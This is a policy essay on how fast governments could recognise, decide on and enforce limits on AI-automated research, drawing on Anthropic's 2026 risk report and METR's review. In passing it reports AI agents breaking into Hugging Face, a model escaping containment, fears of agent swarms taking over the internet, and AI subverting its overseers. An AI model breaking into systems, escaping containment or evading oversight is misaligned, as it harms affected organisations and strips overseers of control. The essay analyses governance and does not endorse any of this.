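The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was less confident in it, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Recognition can also be slow inside a company. The commentary mentions Anthropic's admission, elsewhere in the report, that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

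The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

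The public sentence was accurate if 1.97 is right. But an estimate of this kind is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and readers of the public version would not have known that the number was so close to 2. Whether the true figure is above or below 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses 2 as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary, progress counts as dramatically accelerated under the policy if it is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

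Even the meaning of "twice as fast" is unclear. The safety policy compares today's pace with the past. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August statement compared today's pace with how fast research would go now without AI. The two comparisons can give quite different answers. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.18), so AI would be making it only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The company could truthfully report either that its pace had nearly doubled or that AI was still well short of doubling it.

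METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's report and the company's policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

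### How long recognition took

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Recognition took about 13 months if counted from October 2025, when the measured speed-up began, or about 16 weeks if counted from 15 July 2026, when Anthropic's models may already have been past the early warning threshold.

These are long delays. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double once in 16 weeks and grow about twelvefold in 13 months. Sixteen weeks would use up most or all of a window of a few months and almost a third of a one-year window. If nobody has a usable warning until the end of those weeks, the window opens only then, but it will be shorter than if the warning had come earlier.

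Neither figure is exact, though. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but METR thinks something other than AI was probably part of the reason at first. AI speeding up AI research, the change governments would most want to know about, may have become important only months later, and nobody has established when.

Nobody could have recognised a change of pace on the day it started, either. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) re-plots METR's graph and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on the index. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, so the old trend was about 15 points a year. A month after such a change, models would be only a little over one point ahead of the old trend. Yet two models that became available on the same date can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. The speed-up would take about six weeks to produce a gap of that size, and it would then take several more releases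 to show that the gap was growing. Even perfect disclosure would therefore have left a lag of some months.

The date of 15 July has a different problem. METR's question applies to that date because it is the last day the August risk report covered, not because the models are known to have crossed the threshold then. They may have crossed it earlier or not at all, since METR said only that a crossing was plausible.

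The end point of the recognition lag is just as uncertain. The lag ends when responsible officials accept what has happened, and a nonprofit's report doesn't ensure that they will, so the real lag may be longer and may not have ended yet. But Anthropic had already disclosed some of what was in the report, so an official who believed the company could have recognized what was happening sooner.

| Event taken as the end of the lag | Since the speed-up began (October 2025) | Since the possible crossing (15 July 2026) |
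|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, 14 August | 10 months | 4 weeks |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | 11 months | 8 weeks |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 13 months | 16 weeks |

The first row includes a delay from the reporting process itself. The August report came out 30 days after the last events it covered. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

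### One report, several conclusions

More evidence may not shorten the recognition lag, because people may not agree on what it means. At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI research to become highly automated soon, leading to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not be enough to get them to agree.

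Suppose a company reports that AI now does nearly all its engineering. Somebody who thinks of research as a long list of tasks will conclude that most of the list is done, while somebody who thinks progress depends on choosing the right experiment, which is still a human job, will see a better tool. Toner and colleagues describe a similar split among observers of AI research in general. Some compare using AI tools to writing in a modern programming language instead of machine code, while others see the early stages of a runaway loop.

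People drew different conclusions from METR's assessment. Cotra extrapolated from it to superintelligence within a year, while Tadepalli used it to estimate that AI caused less than half of the speed-up. Davidson moved much further towards expecting full automation soon than towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow. dprkay thought the data also fitted a single large jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

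The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a more thorough challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did, but they aren't. The speed-up that METR measured might therefore be the same one that OpenAI had a year earlier, reaching Anthropic late.

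This reading would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because METR's baseline period includes the months after OpenAI had already sped up. It would change what a government should expect, because a one-off improvement in training methods raises the pace once, whereas a feedback loop keeps raising it. The main evidence against nostalgebraist's reading is METR's attribution of the speedup to AI, but the reasons for that attribution are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

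It is also unclear how much of the acceleration was private. Nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in the public index, without any internal models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, and that the internal models rule this out. If nostalgebraist is right, outsiders could see that Anthropic had sped up but not why, and they would need to know why to judge whether to expect more.

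This disagreement slows recognition, which supports the case for calling recognition lag decisive. It also weakens that case, because a lag is decisive only if effort can shorten it. If the two camps would read any evidence differently, gathering more of it could shorten the lag very little. Toner and colleagues don't go that far, and still think better data on the automation of research would be valuable. Data also seem able to narrow the disagreement without ending it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and many others revised their forecasts after reading METR's assessment, even if they ended up in different places.

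### What companies have to disclose

Ideally, an indicator would change before the capabilities themselves do. Toner and colleagues divide the candidates into general measures of AI capability, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs from inside the companies. The first two are getting less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that the ability of even public models to contribute to AI research is becoming harder to measure, and Anthropic's best tests had the same problem in August. That leaves the signs from inside the companies, which outsiders can't collect for themselves.

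*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes several such measures. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of people, which should rise as AI takes over researchers' work. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they move from running experiments to checking what AI has run, AI has taken over a higher level of the work, whatever the benchmarks show. The paper also suggests counting how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them, and tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR might have learned something about that last comparison from the check that Anthropic dropped.

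The law requires very little disclosure of this evidence. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the new transparency rules for advanced AI did not focus on indicators of automated research, and that information about such research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If a company finds that its research is going twice as fast and that the risk is low, it has to report the finding about risk but has no clear duty to report the speedup.

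New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a doubling of research speed is not an incident in any ordinary sense, since nothing has gone wrong. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider in assessing a model's risks. But signatories only have to complete their report on a model before they put it on the European market, and a company may use the model for its own research long before that, or never sell it.

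*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three weaknesses in American and European rules from 2025. It is often unclear whether the rules cover AI systems that companies use internally. Where they do, compliance tends to mean an assessment at one point in time, although companies keep changing these systems. Regulators also mostly know only what the companies tell them.

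None of these rules would have required Anthropic to give METR access. Other companies could decline to do the same, and a government would then have to guess whether their research was accelerating too.

### Warnings without proof

The main objection to this case is that by the autumn of 2026 nobody needed a leak or an inspector to know that something was happening. Anthropic published its figures on automated coding in June and said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster. On 12 September, while METR was still working in the company, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Later that month, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for a new model. Mowshowitz is impatient with people who were surprised in November, because those with the secret information "were already shouting from the rooftops" about what it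 meant.

On this view, officials had notice of the danger but lacked proof. A government can start preparing without proof, and a good deal of preparation makes sense even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated.

Still, a warning from a company is weak evidence for an official who has to defend an expensive decision. In their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain that METR's findings matter because details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. Anthropic was then preparing what could be the largest share offering in history, and anyone could have dismissed Amodei's warning as marketing, or as an attempt to get rules that would hurt competitors, without looking unreasonable. METR's staff, who follow this subject for a living and had heard the same warnings, also expected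 much less acceleration than they found.

Proof like METR's also takes little work. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, and the difficult part is getting access. If a similar assessment had started in April 2026, it would have had less data, but officials might have had independent evidence that summer. Few other ways to shorten a government's response by several months are likely to take less work. This is probably the best argument for recognition as the binding lag, and it holds even if recognition isn't the longest lag.

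But officials could have asked for the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should want to see METR's full report and everything else the company knows. Congress could issue a subpoena without passing a new law, and it would get around the redactions, though it would not resolve the disagreements about what the evidence means. If legislators have heard the warnings and choose not to demand the data, the delay that follows looks more like slowness in deciding than in finding out.

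## The case for decision lag: warnings are heard but contested

Officials who have heard a warning still have to decide what to do, and the harms of acting are easier to see than the benefits. If a government orders AI companies to slow down, share prices and investment fall right away, and the country may lose its lead over others. If the order prevents a disaster, many people will say the disaster was never going to happen. Waiting another month does no visible harm. The choice looks much the same a month later, so a government can keep waiting without ever deciding not to act.

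On this view, officials could know enough and still not act. Better evidence would help only a little, because the drawbacks of acting would still be certain, the benefits would still be disputed, and a rival might not stop. Like the case for recognition lag, this case is a reconstruction. It draws on what people asked governments to do in 2026 and how governments responded.

### July to December 2026

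In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Amodei cited the break-in and AI's growing ability to build its successors as reasons, and that he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

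President Trump replied the next day. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out.

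Two weeks later Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed an accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its steps as voluntary. The steps include internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some companies were already taking some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

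On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, religious organisations and the public, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The article mentions no power to inspect a company or give it orders. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The report is therefore due on 1 February 2027.

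In a television interview on 8 November, Trump was open to AI safeguards, according to the Reuters headline *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). Between those dates, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

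| Date (2026) | Days since the letter | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 0 | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Request |
| 12 September | 46 | Amodei's call for a slowdown | Request |
| 14 September | 48 | Trump's "hoax" posts | Statement |
| 29 September | 63 | White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| 4 October | 68 | Super Intelligence Force | New body, report due on day 188 |
| 8 November | 103 | Trump open to guardrails | Statement |
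| 9 November | 104 | Paris Call | Voluntary promise |
| 19 November | 114 | Trump against "robust regulation" | Statement |
| 23 November | 118 | UN call for a framework | Request, with a deadline in November 2027 |

None of these events created a new legal duty for an AI company to slow down its automated research or open it to inspection. By 5 December, 130 days had passed since the letter. On METR's trend, time horizons grew by a factor of about 2.3 in that period, and they will have more than tripled by the time the task force reports. The report may only start the debate about what to do.

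The White House reacted quickly, though. Trump answered Amodei within a day, the accord came after 17 days and the task force after 22. Getting leaders to pay attention sooner would have shortened the decision lag very little in the autumn of 2026.

### Disbelief or indecision

This record could also support the previous section's case, since a president who calls the danger a hoax does not seem to have accepted that anything has changed.

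But Trump's posts rejected the claim that AI would take over the world, which is different from the change in question, that AI is speeding up AI research. An official can believe every figure about the pace of research and still expect the result to be good. Trump's reasons were also mostly about competition. On 14 September he said that China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and METR's data are not relevant to that. This fits decision lag better than recognition lag.

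Trump's shift over the 55 days between 14 September and 8 November is harder to classify. METR published its assessment three days before the interview, so new evidence may have played a part, but the midterm elections had also just taken place. *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Qian, an AI governance researcher at Tsinghua University, who pointed to the timing after the elections and to public opposition to data centres. Xiao thought it remained to be seen whether the federal government would take concrete action. If votes influenced the president, more evidence about AI research would have influenced him less than it influenced the forecasters.

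### When fear of China justifies waiting

Most arguments for waiting in 2026 were based on competition with China. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead and still face whatever its rival builds. Whether this risk makes waiting sensible depends on three beliefs, which a small calculation can treat separately.

Suppose a government puts a value S on both countries slowing down, R on both racing, and L on slowing down alone while the rival carries on. Let q be the chance that the rival slows down if the government does, and assume that the rival keeps racing otherwise. Slowing down is the better choice if

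q × S + (1 − q) × L > R

which is the same as q > (R − L)/(S − L), provided that S is greater than L. The values below are invented.

| Beliefs | S | R | L | Chance of the rival slowing that would justify slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is fairly safe and second place is worthless | 100 | 90 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Racing is risky and second place is bad | 100 | 60 | 40 | Above 33% |
| Racing is worse than coming second | 100 | 30 | 40 | Any |

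Trump's public remarks fit the first row closely. He described the race as having a winner and a loser, with no second place, which puts L near zero. If the dangers are a hoax, R is almost as high as S. Before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That makes q small. Someone who holds all three beliefs is consistent in refusing to slow down, so an opponent has to change at least one of them.

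In the third row, fear of China is no longer a reason to wait. If the main danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, it matters less which country builds it, and winning the race could mean having the disaster first. The matter is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a rival that carries on alone may lose control of its own system, and the country that slowed down would suffer too. That lowers L as well as R, so slowing down alone helps mainly by gaining time or by making the rival more likely to stop.

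A lead in AI can also make a government less willing to act, even though a leader has more room to pause than a follower. Trump said that he hadn't wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading", as Rugaber and colleagues report, and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" If Chinese models are eight months behind, as IFP estimates, a two-month American pause would use up a quarter of the lead, provided Chinese research continues at about today's pace. If Chinese research had sped up fourfold, the same pause would use up the whole lead. A government that cares above all about the lead therefore has a reason to take any pause it needs early, before research in the other country accelerates.

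The argument also applies to fewer measures than politicians apply it to. A halt on training might let China gain ground. But a requirement to report research speed to an agency would hardly slow the research, and neither would hiring people who can understand the reports, so fear of China is not a good reason to delay either measure.

There is little evidence about whether China would refuse. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, a small step that would have been pointless if neither cared about accidents. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) described Europe and China as worried while Trump dismissed the concerns. In the Global Times article, Xiao argued that AI competition need not be zero-sum and pointed to Chinese rules on humanlike AI and on agents. But a Chinese academic has reasons to present China as the responsible party, and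 product rules do not show that Beijing would limit its laboratories' research. An American official could fairly put q anywhere from very low to about even, and in the middle row of the table, either answer is possible within that range.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI policy and now a member of the task force, made a different objection to the plan for legislation that Amodei published in November. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

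The argument behind the phrase is usually that safety tests, outside evaluators and waiting periods cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden the small one much more. The largest companies also have the experts a new agency would consult, and they will suggest tests they can already pass. A slowdown also keeps the leading companies ahead. They can therefore gain from a rule even if it costs them money, and they will call it a safety measure whether or not they gain from it. On this view, it is prudent to hesitate over a law that the industry's leaders have asked for.

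There are some grounds for suspecting Anthropic's motives. It was preparing to sell shares when it called for rules, and it has more to lose than most from cheap competitors. The employees who signed the July letter may own shares too. But a suspicious motive is weak evidence about the danger. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, also found that the company's research was speeding up.

In September Trump raised nearly the opposite objection, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A light rule with a lot of paperwork might protect the leading AI companies, and a long halt might ruin them, so which objection applies depends on the draft. Capture is a reason to have people outside the industry write the rule, and to exempt small developers who pose little risk. These objections are about the terms of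 regulation, which take time to settle, but they don't show that there should be no regulation.

The objection does help explain why the decision takes so long. People who trust the companies take their warnings as evidence of danger, while people who distrust them take the same warnings as evidence of self-interest. As the industry's requests become more insistent, both groups can become more certain of their view.

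### How long legislatures take

Politicians need time to pass a law even when they agree. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI. They found that several of those that became law had taken more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and they give three examples.

| Provision | Days from proposal to enactment | Growth in AI time horizons over the same period, on METR's trend |
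|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships at the National Weather Service that may involve AI | 664 | about 67-fold |
| AI training for federal purchasing staff | 445 | about 17-fold |
| Changes to systems and processes in a law against human trafficking | 435 | about 16-fold |

Hung and colleagues chose these long cases as examples and do not report an average. Choosing long cases overstates the typical delay, but leaving out bills that never pass, because they have no enactment date, understates it. A power to halt AI training would also face organised opposition from some of the richest companies in the world, whereas almost nobody would spend money to stop a weather research fellowship. On the other hand, legislators had no reason to hurry with the fellowships, and Congress can act within days when most of its members are frightened.

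*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) calculates that the European Union's AI Act came into force about 610 days after the launch of ChatGPT. That count understates how long the EU took, because the European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the act then took another two years to apply.

The same paper uses these dates to simulate two ways of responding faster. Passing the law a year earlier reduces the total burden on society by 64%, while rolling it out in one year instead of two reduces it by only 30%. However, the model places the midpoint of the response halfway through the rollout, so passing the law a year earlier moves the midpoint by a full year, while cutting a year from the rollout moves it by only six months. Per month of movement, the two strategies do almost equally well. The difference between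 them is therefore not direct support for working on decisions first. The results are consistent with the earlier conclusion that a month saved is worth the same wherever it comes from, and they provide little evidence about which month is easier to save.

If Congress passes a law and leaves the details to an agency, the agency must then make its own decisions. White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, and public comment takes another 30 to 60, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Together these steps can last four or five months, which is longer than the shortest window. Congress can remove most of this delay when it writes the law, by exempting the agency from review, setting a short deadline or waiving the comment period. A 2012 Government Accountability Office survey found that agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without first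 giving public notice.

### A committee for one subject

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a joint select committee to help Congress act faster. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that automated AI research is dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, and that such a committee gives it the best chance of doing so.

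A joint select committee has members from both the House and the Senate and works on one subject. Without one, bills on AI can pass through separate House and Senate committees on commerce, the armed services, intelligence and the courts, each with its own chair, staff and hearings. A joint committee could hear the classified and commercial evidence once and write one bill.

Whether it would speed up the decision depends on what happens to the bill afterwards. In August 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee to reduce the budget deficit and gave it until 23 November, less than four months, to agree on a plan. Congress also promised a quick vote in both houses with no amendments. The committee had six members from each party, and they failed to agree, even though the procedure had removed almost every cause of delay except disagreement.

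A committee on AI might do better, since concern about AI is less partisan than views on taxes. The precedent still suggests that a committee would help most if a majority in Congress wants a law but lacks the time or forum to write one. It would help much less if members disagree about whether the danger is real, or if the president would veto the law.

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a student of public policy at Oxford, suggests leaving individual decisions to standing expert bodies. Elected representatives would set broad limits, and experts would act quickly within them, subject to audit and review. Enow wrote about how governments adopt AI, but the idea would also apply to how they might stop it. The slow political argument would take place before the emergency, as Friedman proposed for taxes.

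### A refusal is not a delay

Once a government has weighed the evidence and decided not to regulate, the decision lag is over, even if the decision was a mistake. People who wanted regulation tend to call such a decision a delay, which makes the case for decision lag look stronger than it is.

Trump's position in September could be read as a refusal of this kind. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing things that were bad or potentially bad. This is a way of governing AI in which the president deals with problems one at a time and Congress writes no general rules. Someone could think it reckless and still accept that Trump had made a decision. The remark of 19 November against robust regulation is also consistent with this approach.

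Other parts of the record look more like real delay. The accord leaves open whether its steps should become law, and the task force has been told to work out what the government's responsibility is. The delay is clearer in North Carolina, where the executive branch can set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams by itself but needs the legislature to create penalties. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that two bills with enforcement provisions were still in committee. Legislators had voted neither of them down, so nobody has to explain why nothing happened. A member of the state's AI Leadership Council told the researchers that "there's probably not going to be legislative action on this".

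Whether a government is refusing to act or only delaying makes no difference to the response window, since the danger grows equally fast in both cases. It matters a great deal, however, for which remedies would work. Faster procedures shorten a delay, but if a government is going to refuse, they only bring the refusal forward. The problem in that case would be that the government is unlikely ever to get through the decision stage. Persuasion, an election, or an accident bad enough to change people's minds could change that.

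### Fast decisions on narrow threats

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could decide very quickly. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

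The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern, as Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) also reported. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said that the method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that it had received only verbal evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American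 interests (Bove, 2026).

The same government's general policy on AI moved far more slowly than the narrow measure, which took a few days and was compulsory. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI on returning to office in January 2025 and issued a fuller one of his own more than 16 months later, in early June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that order asks companies, but does not require them, to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

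The government may have acted too quickly in June. If Anthropic's account is right, officials took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of a weakness that was common across the industry. Anthropic is not a neutral witness, and officials may have known things they did not share. But the company also supports a government power to block unsafe models, and it complained that nobody had to show evidence or follow a process. With more time, officials might have made a better decision, which is Kennedy's point about haste.

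A second case came in December. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The agency could decide quickly partly because it was only making a request.

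These cases strongly suggest that Washington can decide in time. In both, there was a single identifiable threat, only a few companies were involved, an agency clearly had responsibility, and no vote in Congress was needed. Officials also didn't have to choose between safety and the race with China, because keeping a powerful model from foreign users, or keeping code-breaking methods out of circulation, could serve both. The government's own adoption of AI shows the same preference for measures that help in that race. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to start using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, a quarter of the time the task force has for its report.

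Automated AI research has few of these features. It has no single victim, it makes money for the companies that do it and strengthens their country, and no particular agency is responsible for it. The June order limited who could use two finished models, but it did not restrict what Anthropic's American staff did with them or what the company trained next.

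## The case for implementation lag: a decision needs powers, staff and tools

The case for implementation lag is that most of the delay comes after the decision. To comply with the June order on Fable 5, Anthropic only had to switch off two products. An order to slow automated research would require much more. If the president decided tomorrow to issue one, he might find that no law clearly allows it, that too few officials understand the research, that nobody can check whether a company has obeyed, and that no agency has rehearsed any of this.

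This position is again a reconstruction, though some authors come close to it. IFP writes that managing rapid AI progress will be impossible without a state authority that other governments, industry and the public trust. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards against misuse of very advanced AI can take years to set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a broader mismatch between how fast legislation moves and how fast capabilities change.

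### What a halt order would need

A president who wanted to act before Congress passed a new law would have to stretch existing law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets presidents block transactions in a declared emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. An American company's experiments on its own computers don't clearly meet either condition. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents give defence orders priority and direct scarce materials. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, but ordering a company to do less work is a bigger step. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down his order within eight weeks because no law had authorised it.

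The European Union has more explicit powers. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the act largely exempts research and development on a model before its release, which is when much automated research happens. It's less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a company sells in Europe and also uses for its own research.

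On paper, British ministers could act fastest. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations at once. These lapse within about a week unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. But the act applies only to emergencies that threaten serious damage, such as loss of life. Ministers could probably use it after an AI disaster, but would struggle to argue that a company's research going too fast was itself an emergency.

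The order also has to define the work it forbids. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop security fixes and customer products along with the research. A ban on research that AI directs would be narrower, but a company could get around it by having an employee click "approve" on thousands of experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would apply whether people or AI did the work, but it relies on capability tests that are becoming too easy for the best models.

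Congress has some draft wording to start from. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026 that IFP describes, would require reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without prompting. This wording may work well for deciding when a company must report to the government, but a ban that used it could cover nearly every good coding model.

OpenAI used a simpler definition when it paused some of its own work in September. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Officials could copy that definition in an afternoon, because it specifies which models are covered and they wouldn't have to judge the purpose of the work. Research could still continue with slightly older models, so the definition suits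 the first weeks of a halt better than a long one.

Someone must then find the computers running the research. The chips that run a company's experiments can also serve its customers, and a developer may rent them from several cloud providers. Those providers know who is renting the chips but not necessarily what the chips are computing. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop the research in minutes, but it would also stop everything else running there. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work out in advance, with data centre operators and AI companies, how to pause particular research jobs. This would be harder for Britain and the EU, because the largest American developers do much of their training in the United States, where British and EU inspectors have no right of entry.

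Finally, the order needs a rule for restarting. In September, OpenAI could set its own conditions for resuming, which were to test its fixes and attack them itself. It would not continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run. A government would have to say what evidence is good enough and who judges it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and admits that it's hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If a government wrote this standard into a halt order now, developers might have no way to meet it, but without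 any standard, the halt would probably end when political support ran out.

### Who would carry it out

In the United States, much of the work would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. It expects that managing a coordinated response to automated research would cost substantially more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

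The sum works out at about $457,000 per employee, but AI hardware is expensive. By IFP's figures, one rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal set of machines for developing ways to check compliance might cost tens of millions. IFP hopes that industry would donate much of this hardware. Without donations, one such purchase could take a large part of CAISI's annual budget.

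Supervision also takes many people. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outside auditors or supervisors inside certain AI companies, and compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. Two such posts at each of five companies would take 50 people, more than a quarter of the 184, not counting anyone needed to test models or write rules.

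Recruiting inspectors takes time too. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in 2023, according to the government's personnel office, and some inspectors would also need a security clearance. If the window is only a few months, an inspector CAISI begins recruiting on the day of the decision might start work as the window closes. Even METR's staff, who already knew the subject and had Anthropic's cooperation, needed eleven weeks there.

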